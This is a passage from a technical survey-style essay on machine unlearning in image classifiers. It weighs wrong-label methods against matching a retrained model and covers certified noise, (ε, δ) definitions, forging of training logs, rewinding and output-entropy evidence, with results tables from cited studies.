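*ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to prefer misprediction over a match with retraining. People who ask a service to remove their data can judge the removal only by how the system behaves. If it still uses the knowledge, even because it can infer it from the remaining data, they see no difference and have little reason to trust the removal. They never see a retrained model for comparison, and retraining is an uncertain standard anyway, because retrained models vary with the training settings and different datasets can produce similar weights. Lee and colleagues therefore want the model to be as useless as possible on the forgotten knowledge, though they keep the retrained model as the reference for membership inference.

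This argument is persuasive for a system that recognises faces. Someone the system can identify wants it to stop identifying them, and knowing what it would have done without their photographs doesn't help them. But if each person is a separate class, the request is a class deletion, and the two standards agree. The person also wants the system not to recognise them in future photographs, which are not in the forget set.

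*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) names this difference. *Untraining* removes the influence of particular examples and need not cause errors on them. *Unlearning* removes a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. A person's request not to be recognised and a request to remove dangerous knowledge both call for unlearning, so failure is a sensible outcome in these cases. But the aim is for the model to do no better than one that never learned the concept, and it need not do worse.

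The argument is weaker for the age classifier. A person gains little if the network puts one listed photograph in the wrong age group and another photograph of them in the right one. The argument is stronger when the answer is sensitive. A model of bankruptcy risk, retrained without someone's record, may still predict their bankruptcy from people with similar finances, and a deliberate error would block that inference. However, the model could make the same inference about a stranger whose record it was never trained on. A wrong prediction could also lead a lender to refuse the person a loan, so in this case an inert model would be better for them than a confidently wrong one.

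Lee and colleagues did not apply their own standard when the data to be forgotten was a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training photographs. They instead judged that experiment by closeness to the retrained model, and their main method did best by that measure. After the method was applied, a ResNet-18 still classified all of the forgotten photographs correctly, while the retrained model classified 95.6 percent of them correctly.

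### If the attacker has the weights

The attacker Graves and colleagues had in mind can examine the whole network, not just the final layer's output. Lee and colleagues tested what such an attacker could recover. They used random labelling to make All-CNN, a small image network, forget one class of CIFAR-10. The network then classified 13 percent of that class's training photographs correctly. Next, they froze everything below the final layer and trained a new final layer on the representations, which is called a *linear probe*. Accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 98 percent, about the same as for the original network. The probe reached 41 percent on a retrained model.

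Wrong labels therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker trying to restore the network's ability to recognise the class. Some of this ability comes from features learned on the other nine classes, since the retrained model still reached 41 percent. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also finds that a forgotten class can remain separable in a retrained model. Because the attacker needs labelled examples of the class to train the probe, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a private photograph could leak.

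Jung and colleagues left the encoder of a ResNet-18 unchanged and recalculated the final layer, with no further training, so that images from three CIFAR-10 classes would get scores near zero. Accuracy on the forgotten training images fell to 0.4 percent, while test accuracy on the other classes was 95.3 percent. The network also got a perfect score on a membership test, as the retrained model did. In the revised paper, they report that a simple linear correction recovered most of the lost accuracy for 14 existing methods.

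### If similar photographs must still get the right answer

In random-subset deletion, no general feature of frogs separates the forgotten photographs from the others, so a network that gets only the forgotten ones wrong must still hold details of those photographs and rely on them. Chundawat and colleagues argue the same about the Boeings, saying that the model still has the information and uses it to produce wrong answers. They found a similar pattern with recordings of brain activity from epilepsy patients. After random labelling of 50 recordings, accuracy on them was 30 percent, compared with 70 percent for a retrained model and 74 percent for their own method.

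The SVHN result is more extreme, since the network misread over nine in ten of the forgotten images and correctly read about the same share of new ones. Making a network fail on most of the forgotten images therefore need not reduce its accuracy on similar data, although it did so severely in Cha and colleagues' experiments. But the network had to keep some way to tell the forgotten images from new ones. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a service to stop using their photograph, but it is a poor result for someone who wants to hide that the photograph was ever in the training data.

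## The case for matching a model trained without the data

Hiding that a photograph was in the training data requires a network that nobody can tell apart from one trained without that photograph. Most formal definitions of unlearning start from this requirement and borrow their mathematics from *differential privacy*, a theory of how to publish results based on personal data without revealing whether the data included any one person's record.

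### Two inequalities

Retraining and unlearning both involve chance, so the usual definition compares the probabilities of what the two procedures produce. Triantafillou and colleagues give it in a form that Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi published in 2021. A procedure satisfies *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every training set, every forget set and every set R of possible weights:

Pr[retrained weights in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned weights in R] + δ

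Pr[unlearned weights in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained weights in R] + δ

R can be the set of all weights that give a network some property one might check, such as calling a certain frog a truck. Whichever property one checks, it must be about equally likely after unlearning and after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. They may differ by a factor of up to 1.1 when ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 when ε = 1. δ is a small extra allowance for rare events. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every network with the same probability.

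The first inequality requires the unlearned model to show behavior that is common among retrained models, and the second rules out behavior that is very rare among them.

Golatkar and colleagues express the same idea in terms of an attacker who has the weights w. The attacker can apply any *readout function* f to them, meaning any calculation at all. The network's answer on one photograph is a readout, and so is an attempt to reconstruct a training image. The engineer applies a "scrubbing" procedure S to the weights, and the scrubbing is perfect for a given f if:

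KL( P(f(S(w)) | all the data) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | retain set only) ) = 0

A Kullback–Leibler divergence of zero means that the readout looks the same whether or not the original training included the forget set. The comparison procedure, S₀, must not use the forget set. Otherwise, an engineer could choose "retrain on everything" as S₀, leave the network unchanged, and still get a perfect match.

Nobody knows in advance which readout an attacker will try. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the full weights distinguish a model after unlearning from a model trained without the data at least as well as any readout does, so it is enough to make the distributions of the weights match. In their example of the digit 9, dropping the label from the list of outputs changes one readout, but an attacker can still use all the others.

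Both definitions compare the unlearned model with one that still had the retain set, so they concern only the additional information. Both models have whatever a network can learn about frogs from the other 49,900 photographs. That knowledge cannot help anyone tell the models apart, so the engineer has no reason to remove it.

The condition of Golatkar and colleagues does not guarantee a useful network. Replacing the weights with the same fixed numbers every time would satisfy it, because the result would not depend on any data. They therefore minimise the loss on the retain set plus λ times the divergence, where λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for more complete forgetting.

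### Why a forgotten photograph can still get the right answer

Neither definition mentions errors. For random-subset deletion, two results show how many errors to expect.

Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove that if the engineer chooses the forget set at random, a retrained model's expected accuracy on it equals the model's accuracy on the whole population of such photographs. The retrained weights depend only on the retained photographs, so the model has never seen the forgotten ones. Because those are also independent draws from the same population, they are equivalent to test photographs.

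That result is about an average. *Ascent Fails to Forget* limits how far a single retrained model can stray from it. With n forgotten photographs:

Pr[forget-set accuracy and test accuracy differ by t or more] ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For the engineer's 100 photographs, a difference of 20 percentage points has a probability below one in a thousand. An accuracy of zero would be a difference of 95 points, which has a probability below one in 10⁷⁸. The bound tightens quickly as the forget set grows. With 5,000 photographs, a difference of three points has a probability of at most about one in 4,000.

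Both results depend on choosing the photographs to remove at random. If people mostly ask to remove unusual photographs, a retrained model may well do worse on them than on test data.

Wu and colleagues also measured these accuracies after making ResNet-18 networks forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth of the training set. They compared several methods with retraining. The figures are percentages.

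| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| More training on the retain set | 99.7 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| SalUn | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |

A model retrained without the forget set had almost the same accuracy on those photographs as on test photographs, as the theory predicts. Gradient ascent produced by far the lowest accuracy on the forget set, but only because it ruined the whole classifier. Wu and colleagues conclude that low accuracy on the forget set is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for unlearning in this setting.

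SalUn, which trains selected weights on wrong labels, came closer to retraining than the other approximate methods in this comparison. Its accuracy on the forget set was four points higher than the retrained model's, so by this standard it made too few errors. Training on wrong labels therefore need not make a model mispredict every forgotten example. If the goal is to match retraining, both too many and too few errors count against a method.

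*Ascent Fails to Forget* criticizes gradient ascent, but its bound describes the retrained model and holds no matter which method produced the unlearned one.

### The cost of getting ten photographs wrong

A made-up example shows how large the mismatch is in terms of ε. Suppose a retrained model errs on 6 percent of forgotten photographs, independently of one another, while a wrong-label method makes the network err on all of them. Choose ten forgotten photographs, and let R be all the weights that make a network get every one of the ten wrong. For the retrained model:

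Pr[all ten wrong] = 0.06¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³

That is about 6 in 10 trillion. For the wrong-label model the probability is 1, so the second inequality becomes:

1 ≤ e^ε · (6 × 10⁻¹³) + δ

If δ is small, e^ε must be at least 1.7 trillion, so ε must be at least 28. The two probabilities can then differ by a factor of more than a trillion, which is no protection. Each further photograph raises the minimum ε by about 2.8, so for the engineer's 100 photographs it would be about 281.

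The first inequality is even harder to satisfy. A retrained model almost always gets at least one of the ten right. If the wrong-label model never does, e^ε is multiplied by zero, so no value of ε helps. The inequality would then hold only with a δ of nearly 1, and a δ that large would permit anything. An ε of about 28 is enough for both events only if the wrong-label model occasionally gets one right, say in one run out of a thousand.

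It is generous to assume that the errors are independent, since some photographs are so hard that most retrained models misclassify them. If each of the ten had a 90 percent chance of being misclassified after retraining, getting all ten wrong would require an ε of only about 1. But the definition has to hold for every forget set, including one of ten easy photographs.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the labels

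If the engineer draws random labels only from the wrong classes and the training reaches its target, unlearning produces networks that retraining would hardly ever produce. The model may label a frog image "truck" in one run and "ship" in another, but never "frog", the answer that nearly every retrained model would give.

To bring the two distributions together, the noise has to blur the difference between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones. An engineer can do this by adding random numbers to the weights themselves. Golatkar and colleagues show that with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, the divergence is at most:

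(average squared distance between the two sets of weights) / (2σ²)

The average is over pairs of training runs with the same random seed. The engineer can increase forgetting by moving the weights closer to the retrained ones, adding more noise, or both. With unlimited noise, the network forgets the data completely but becomes useless.

A guarantee requires a proven limit Δ on the distance. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns models that many parties train together without a central server, uses a standard formula from differential privacy:

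σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ, the noise on a single weight, is 9.7 times Δ. In a network with ten million weights, the total displacement is √10,000,000 times as large, or about 31,000 times Δ. This kind of guarantee therefore greatly disturbs the weights of a large network unless Δ is tiny.

There are models for which Δ is small. Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, study losses that are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere like a bowl and have a single lowest point. If r is the fraction of the data to be forgotten, L the greatest steepness of the loss and μ its least curvature, the retrained optimum lies within this distance of the original one:

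(r / (1 − r)) · (L/μ)

For 100 photographs out of 50,000, the first factor is 0.002. The method then moves the weights towards the retrained optimum and adds noise at the end. The amount of noise required shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps.

This method uses the forget set to guide the training as well as to set the amount of noise, whereas earlier certified methods of its type used it only to set the noise. A method can therefore learn from the forget set during unlearning and still have a guarantee. Van Waerebeke and colleagues list fine-tuning on random labels among the methods without a guarantee, but they acknowledge that such methods have beaten certified ones on popular benchmarks.

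The loss of a deep network is not convex, so this proof does not cover it. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) instead proposes continuing to train on the retain set while adding noise at every step. The engineer first shrinks the weights if they are too large, then limits the size of each update. These limits control how far a run that starts from the original network can be from one that starts from a retrained network. The noise gradually hides the remaining difference.

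This method can severely reduce accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied it to a small image network trained on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent, and 300 further steps of ordinary training did not restore it.

They also explain why a guarantee of this type takes so much computation to achieve. It holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If a few steps of noisy training gave good accuracy when starting from the trained network, the guarantee implies that they would give similar accuracy when starting from an untrained one. Those steps would then be a faster way to train from scratch, and unlearning would save no time over retraining.

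Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst case with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights, and add noise to one block of weights at a time. This prevents most of the collapse, but the guarantee now holds only if the estimate is right.

This line of work compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data and put through the same noisy procedure. If the noise severely degrades both models, the guarantee still holds, even though the unlearned model gets most of the forgotten photographs wrong. The definition doesn't require errors, but it allows them as long as they are equally likely in both models.

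Adding noise to the weights does not by itself provide a guarantee, either. *WARP* (2025) uses the formulas from differential privacy to choose the noise for deep ResNet networks, but cautions that these networks meet none of the formal conditions, so the resulting ε describes only the level of noise. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) can add less noise by fitting it to the example being removed, since removing an ordinary example barely moves the weights. It gives proofs for some simpler models but leaves deep networks as an open problem.

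So for the networks in most wrong-label experiments, the choice is still between a method that comes with a guarantee but may ruin the model's accuracy and a method without a guarantee.

### Which model to match

How much unlearning should change depends on how much the network owed to the forgotten example. A *memorisation score*, which Feldman proposed in 2020, measures this for an example x with the label y:

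mem(x) = Pr[answer y | trained with x] − Pr[answer y | trained without x]

A typical frog might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because a network that had never seen this picture would almost certainly recognise it anyway. Triantafillou and colleagues contrast such examples with a picture of a cat that someone has labelled "chair". A network can learn this label by heart, but would hardly ever give it otherwise, so the score might be 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. (These figures are invented.)

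A related score, *cross-influence*, measures how much training on one example changes the network's answers on another. Removing an example with low memorisation and cross-influence scores should leave the network almost unchanged. If only the memorisation score is high, the network should lose only its answer on that example.

These scores describe what *untraining* should change. Its reference is a model trained on everything except the listed examples. For *unlearning* in the narrower sense that Triantafillou and colleagues give the word, the reference is a model trained without *any* example of the concept, including those that nobody listed. The two references lead to different requirements:

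| Forget set | What untraining requires | What unlearning requires |
|---|---|---|
| One typical frog, as a sample of all frogs | The network still answers "frog" | The network treats every frog as if it had never seen one |
| One cat labelled "chair", as a sample of many such mistakes | The network stops answering "chair" for this cat | The network shows no effect of any of the mistakes |
| Every frog | The network treats every frog as if it had never seen one | The same |

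Random labelling works better in some of these cases than in others. After the engineer relabels one typical frog as a truck, the network no longer matches the reference for untraining, which predicts "frog". It does not match the reference for unlearning either, because it still classifies all the other frogs correctly. For the mislabelled cat, a random label does break the link to "chair", and retraining would probably also give zero accuracy against the old label. But the retrained network would most likely predict "cat", while the relabelled one has learned to predict "ship" or whichever other label was drawn. The network should stop predicting "frog" under both references only when the forget set contains every frog.

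If the original training satisfied differential privacy, no single example had much influence on the model, so untraining one example requires no change, although unlearning the concept would still require a large one. The privacy guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest version, an ε for one record becomes kε for k records.

The narrower sense of unlearning can be hard to apply because someone has to decide which training examples belong to the concept. That is easy for frogs, but a network may learn general abilities, such as detecting edges, from many different images. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these abilities because there may be no sensible set of examples to leave out.

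### The same weights with a different history

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that nobody can read a network's history from its weights. They compare training to building a Lego castle from bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical brick that is still unused, the builder could hand over the spare and leave the castle as it is. A builder who paints well could even make a different brick look like the requested one.

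The painting is an analogy for *forging*. Each training update depends only on the average effect of the examples in a batch, so a batch without the frog to be unlearned may produce almost the same update as one with it. The owner of a network could therefore take its training log, replace every batch that contained the frog, and present the result as a record of training without it. If unlearning means having weights that training on the retain set *could* have produced, the owner has achieved it without changing the weights.

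Larger batches make this easier, because if the effect of single examples has variance σ², the average over a batch of b random examples has variance σ²/b. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the chosen digit, then kept the batch whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶.

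Such a forgery might pass a loose check, but an inspector who recomputes the training steps could detect existing ones. Repeating the same training step can produce different weights, since rounding can vary between runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. They also argue that a perfect forgery would be hard to find, because its images must have valid pixel values and labels.

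Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Measure of Deception*. They prove, under some conditions on the model and the data, that only a vanishingly small share of all possible examples can reproduce a given update to within a small error. A forger would need very unusual data, which an audit could in principle notice.

These replies make it harder to fake a log, but they do not show that one can tell from a model's weights how it was trained. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that somebody outside the company has to check which procedure it ran. The (ε, δ) definition is already partly about procedures, since it compares all the possible results of two procedures rather than two sets of weights. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner who is free to choose the batches could reproduce even the whole distribution of results.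 The comparison is therefore meaningful only if one fixes the retraining procedure in advance, including how it draws batches. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but an inspector still has to confirm that the company used the certified method.

For the engineer with 100 photographs, this means accuracy can show that a method fails to match retraining, but not that it succeeds. A method that reliably produces networks that get all 100 wrong does not match retraining, and the engineer can tell this without inspecting the training log. But if the networks get 95 right, the method may have removed what it should or done nothing.

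## The case that wrong labels add false knowledge and remove nothing

Even when a network's answers don't show whether a method removed anything, we can still examine how the method's training changes the weights. Jang and colleagues sort the methods that need only the forget set in this way. They criticise random labelling, Boundary Unlearning and SalUn as "learning to malfunction". They propose *rewinding* instead, which moves the weights back towards their state before the network learned the data.

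They also give two practical reasons to avoid wrong labels. A network that learns to call one frog a truck may make the same mistake with similar frogs, and the approach works only for tasks that have class labels. Jang and colleagues could not use random labelling to stop an image generator from drawing the digit 4, because the generator's training involved no labels to replace.

### Moving the weights back

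The simplest form of rewinding is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step. The *task vector* method looks further ahead. It trains the network on the forget set for a while, notes where the weights go, and moves them the opposite way:

θ′ = θ − λ · (θ_FT − θ)

Here θ_FT stands for the weights after the extra training. If that training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, the method with λ = 1 sets it to 0.46.

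Training rarely moves weights in a straight line, so Jang and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a prediction. They trained a small network, InvWNN, on the recorded weight histories of many other networks to estimate a weight's past value from its later ones. To make the classifier unlearn the forget set, the engineer trains it on that set for several epochs and records every weight after each epoch. InvWNN then predicts what each weight was some epochs before the recording began. The engineer puts these predicted weights into the classifier and repeats the process.

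This assumes that training the retrained network further on the forget set would lead to the original network. But the original training mixed the 100 photographs with the other 49,900 from the start. At no point had the network learned everything from the retained photographs and nothing from the others, so InvWNN has to estimate weights the network never had. *Ascent Fails to Forget* describes a more literal form of rewinding by Mu and Klabjan, which comes with a guarantee but requires either stored copies of the model from earlier in training or a lot of computation.

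Rewinding and relabelling score nearly the same on the usual measures. In the test on half of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 85.0 percent after both InvWNN and gradient ascent and 83.3 percent after the task vector, close to the figures for the wrong-label methods. Jang and colleagues judged this experiment insufficient and then tested whether unlearning could undo specific kinds of damage.

One of these tests partly contradicts their objection, because false labels reversed some of the effect of earlier training. Jang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only 1 percent of CIFAR-10 for so long that its loss on test photographs rose, and then made it unlearn that data. Random labelling and SalUn undid some of the damage. Jang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the wrong labels acting as random noise. Of the three rewinding methods, InvWNN also did reasonably well, but gradient ascent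 and the task vector made the loss worse.

*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) describes a newer way to subtract. In each layer, the method finds the few directions in which the forgotten images produce the strongest activations. It estimates how much of the layer's training change lies along those directions, reduces the estimate where retained images use the same directions, and subtracts the result from the weights. Tang and colleagues used it to remove groups of five classes from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. On average, one version of the method left 0.1 percent accuracy on the forgotten classes and 79.3 percent on test images, compared with 0 and 80.5 percent for a retrained model. Random labelling left 9.2 and 80.3 percent. An engineer can therefore remove a class without teaching the network anything false. But the method changed almost nothing when the images were chosen at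 random, because such images have no directions of their own to subtract, so it would not help with the 100 scattered photographs.

### The survey's criticism

Xu and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2023. They wrote that relabelling only confuses the relationship between samples and outputs, and that the parameters may still contain information about each sample. In their summary, they wrote that for complex models, methods of this kind "seldom unlearn information", because it is difficult to offset the influence of the data completely.

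They report no experiment for either statement, and their reason justifies only the milder one, because a method that cannot remove an influence completely may still remove much of it. The survey is also inconsistent about the goal of relabelling. Its overview table lists the method of Graves and colleagues under "strong unlearning", which requires the weights to resemble those of a retrained model, but the criticism in the text suggests that relabelling achieves at most "weak unlearning", which concerns only the final outputs. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) repeats the criticism more carefully, describing relabelling as changing the outputs without *necessarily* removing the evidence of a class from the representations.

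### The argument step by step

None of these papers sets out the whole argument in one place, but it amounts to this:

1. Training on a frog labelled "truck" is ordinary learning.
2. Nothing in the loss asks the network to discard the features it uses to recognise frogs.
3. The cheapest way to produce the new answer is to change the final layer.
4. The old features should therefore survive in the encoder.

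The first two statements follow from the definition of random labelling. The second does not hold for every method that aims at misprediction, since the loss of Jung and colleagues explicitly shrinks the representation. Even where it holds, the features may not survive. Networks learn to detect edges in ordinary training because this helps reduce the loss, even though edge detection is not an explicit objective. They might also lose a feature as a side effect of reducing the loss.

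The claim about the final layer is a prediction. Consider one training step on the frog, with step size η. It raises the score for "truck" relative to the score for "frog", and both parts of the network contribute:

from the final layer: about 2η · (‖h‖² + 1)

from the encoder: about η · ‖Jᵀ(w_truck − w_frog)‖²

Here h is the frog's representation, and J measures how strongly each number in h depends on each encoder weight. Which contribution is larger depends on the network, so the only way to find out is to measure them.

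There is good reason to think that class deletion could happen entirely in the final layer. Late in training, classifiers tend towards a pattern called *neural collapse*. The representations of all frogs gather around one point, the points for different classes spread as far apart as possible, and each class's weights in the final layer line up with its point. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows that in a network with this pattern, changing the final layer alone can bring accuracy on a class close to zero while preserving accuracy on the rest.

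With ten classes and suitable scaling, a frog image scores 1 for "frog" and −1/9 for every other class. If the engineer reverses the sign of the weights for "frog" and leaves the encoder unchanged, the frog image scores −1 for "frog", so the network always gives another answer. A truck image still scores 1 for "truck" and now scores 1/9 for "frog", so the network still classifies it correctly.

The same pattern undermines the argument when the deleted data is a random subset. If neural collapse were complete, the forgotten frogs would have exactly the same representation as the retained ones, so no final layer could give them different answers and the encoder would have to change. Real networks keep some differences between individual frogs, which a final layer might use, but this is clearly harder than reversing the weights for a whole class. The case for predicting that the old features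 survive is therefore much stronger for class deletion than for the engineer's 100 photographs. Even for those photographs, the encoder might not change in the way it would have under retraining.

### Adding and removing at once

A network has a fixed number of weights, so learning something new changes weights that already served another purpose. Networks often lose old abilities when they learn a new task, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*, which makes it hard to say that wrong labels only add knowledge. But a lost ability does not prove that the knowledge behind it was removed. Xu and colleagues caution that analyzing the weights after catastrophic forgetting may still reveal information about the old data.

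Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show how much ordinary fine-tuning can remove. They made a small vision transformer forget 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, froze its encoder, and trained a new final layer to recognise species of flowers. Accuracy was 89.7 percent with the original encoder and 90.3 percent with a retrained one, but only 75.5 percent after random labelling. Random labelling had evidently removed features that were useful for flowers, which shows that a method can remove a lot without removing the right things. Further training on the retained classes, with no wrong labels, also reduced accuracy, to 79.6 percent, so much of the loss may come from continued training rather than from false labels.

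Dolgova and colleagues go further and question whether unlearning should only remove knowledge. They construct a problem with two features. One is a shortcut that predicts the correct answer for every example. The other predicts the correct answer for retained examples and the wrong one for forgotten examples. They scale this second feature so that its helpful and harmful effects cancel when the network trains on all the examples, and the original network learns only the shortcut. When a network is retrained without the forget set, however small that set was, the second feature becomes useful and the network relies on it almost entirely. Restoring an earlier state of the original network could not supply this feature, because the original network had never learned it.

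Random labels produce a telling result in this problem. They train the network towards an undecided answer on the forgotten examples. The network gets there by strengthening the second feature until it cancels the shortcut on those examples. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the second feature's approaches:

(1 − ε) / (2ε)

In this formula, ε is the forgotten fraction of the data. When ε is 1 percent, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the second feature, whereas after retraining the ratio falls to zero. Training on the retain set at the same time does not change this result. The old feature survives, and a new one hides its effect on the forgotten data, which largely matches the objection. But the proof is for a network with five weights, and nobody has shown that deep networks must behave this way.

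### Whether the route matters

Jang and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as weights that work like those of a retrained model. If training on wrong labels produced exactly the weights of a retrained model, it would be odd to object that the network had learned to malfunction on the way. Their objection is therefore best read as a reason to expect wrong labels to miss that goal.

Matching only the retrained network's *answers* is a weaker achievement, and here the route can leave traces. Suppose two networks give identical scores on every photograph. An engineer trains the final layer of each for one step on photograph i, leaving out the constants for simplicity. The scores for photograph j then change by:

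−η · g · (hᵢ · hⱼ)

The list g contains the gap between the current and target probability for each class. These gaps are the same in both networks, but the dot product of the two representations can differ. If it is 10 in one network and 2 in the other, the same step changes the scores five times as much in the first. Dolgova and colleagues prove that the two networks keep identical scores after every such step only if all these dot products agree. An engineer who wants to know whether two networks will respond alike to further training therefore has to compare their representations as well as their answers.

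### Failure without a false label

Gradient ascent uses only the true label, yet it often does worse than training on wrong labels, which suggests that false labels are not the whole problem. *Ascent Fails to Forget* compares 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. Most settings of gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, either left the network almost unchanged or badly damaged it. A few runs made the network forget ten random photographs, but only with the right step size and stopping point.

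The arithmetic of the first step suggests why. When the network is 99.5 percent sure of a frog, gradient ascent pushes the score for "frog" down by only 0.005, about 200 times less than random labelling. This push grows as the network's confidence falls, so a run that starts too slowly can later go too far. Gradient ascent also raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so "truck" gains most. The network may well end up calling the frog a truck even though nobody gave it that label.

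Raising a model's loss on the examples it should forget can also erase what it learned from the retained examples if the two sets are similar, even when no label is false. Take a model with a single weight w and 100 examples that all carry the same information. Its loss is the average of e^(−w) over the examples plus a small penalty of 0.05w², and this total is lowest at w = 1.75. Removing ten examples and retraining gives 1.75 again, because the other 90 carry the same information. If the engineer instead lowers the average loss on the 90 and raises the average loss on the ten, the two effects cancel exactly. Only the penalty remains, and it pulls w to zero, where the model can only guess.

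### What the objection predicts

If wrong labels leave the old features in place, a linear probe should recover more of the forgotten ability from the unlearned network than from a retrained one. Brief training with the correct labels should also restore that ability faster than in a retrained network. Both tests need the retrained network as a baseline because features learned from other classes help it too. For photographs scattered across classes, accuracy is a poor measure of either effect, since the retrained network already gets most of them right.

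If wrong labels add false knowledge, the model should make new errors, both on photographs similar to the forgotten ones and on training examples that were already mislabelled. Jang and colleagues report such errors on mislabelled data. New errors and surviving old features could each occur without the other, so the two halves of the objection need separate tests.

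## What the outputs on forgotten data reveal

Someone who asks a company to forget a photograph usually cannot examine the network's layers. At best, they can submit the photograph and read the ten class probabilities the network returns. These contain more information than the predicted label alone, and researchers have used them to look for differences between forgetting and misprediction.

### The first experiments

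Golatkar and colleagues provided the first evidence, using CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of small photographs of ten celebrities' faces. They pretrained a small All-CNN on a related set with a hundred classes, so that later training runs would stay close to one another, and then trained it on the ten classes. They deleted either a whole class or 100 images of one class from each ten-class set. In Lacuna-10, 100 images were about a quarter of a celebrity's training photographs. When they deleted only 100 images, the network still had to recognise the rest of the class.

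Golatkar and colleagues compared retraining against random labelling, gradient ascent, further training on the retain set, and "hiding", which overwrites the forgotten class's weights in the final layer with random numbers. Their own two methods add noise to the weights, with less on those that matter for the retained data. The "Fisher" version calculates the amount of noise for each weight from a standard measure of its importance, and the "variational" version finds the amount by optimisation.

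The table gives error rates, in percent, after the deletion of 100 images. Each is an average over three runs.

| Method | Faces, forgotten | Faces, test | CIFAR-10, forgotten | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retraining | 15.3 | 10.3 | 19.3 | 14.6 |
| More training on the retain set | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
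| Random labelling | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Hiding the class | 100.0 | 18.2 | 100.0 | 21.0 |
| Fisher noise | 8.0 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 19.8 |
| Variational noise | 8.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 20.9 |

Hiding the class produced the most errors on the forgotten images, but it also made the network misclassify all the other images of that class. Random labelling produced too few errors compared with retraining. Golatkar and colleagues trained for ten epochs on the full data with the relabelled images mixed in, so thousands of correct labels outnumbered the 100 wrong ones, which may explain their small effect. In a repeat with a reduced ResNet-18, random labelling produced errors on 14.3 percent of the forgotten faces and none of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29.0 and 25.2 percent after retraining.

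When Golatkar and colleagues deleted a whole class, random labelling came closer to matching a retrained network than it had with the 100 images. The All-CNN misclassified 90.2 percent of the forgotten faces and 88.1 percent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, while a retrained network misclassified all of them. They write that random labelling and gradient ascent do well on errors, which is fair for class deletion but hardly for the 100 images.

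They then measured the network's confidence by the *entropy* of its output:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is zero when the network is certain and 2.30 when all ten classes have the same probability. It is about 0.04 for the frog that the network recognises with 99.5 percent confidence. After random labelling, the entropies of the forgotten images clustered around 2.30. The retrained network was less confident about these images than the original network was, but its entropies did not cluster around that value.

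An observer could use this cluster to pick out the forgotten images. Golatkar and colleagues call this a *Streisand effect*, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The effect may not show up in the number of errors. If the network gives the true class a probability of 12 percent and every other class slightly less than 10 percent, its output is nearly uniform but its answer is still correct.

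Golatkar and colleagues also trained each network again on all the data, including the forgotten images with their true labels, and recorded the first epoch in which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. Networks treated with random labelling or any of the other simple methods relearned the images quickly, while the noisy networks took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed. They conclude that the simple methods had removed very little information from the weights. This test requires access to the weights, so an outside observer could not run it.

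They also calculated an upper limit on the information their own methods left in the weights. After Fisher noise, the limit was about 3,300 nats for the 100 faces, or about 48 bits per face. One bit is enough to record whether a face was in the training data, so this limit does not rule out an attacker detecting every face, though the true amount of information may be far lower. The noise also raised the error rate on test faces from about 10 percent to 14 percent or more.

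### Membership inference with a separate test for each photograph

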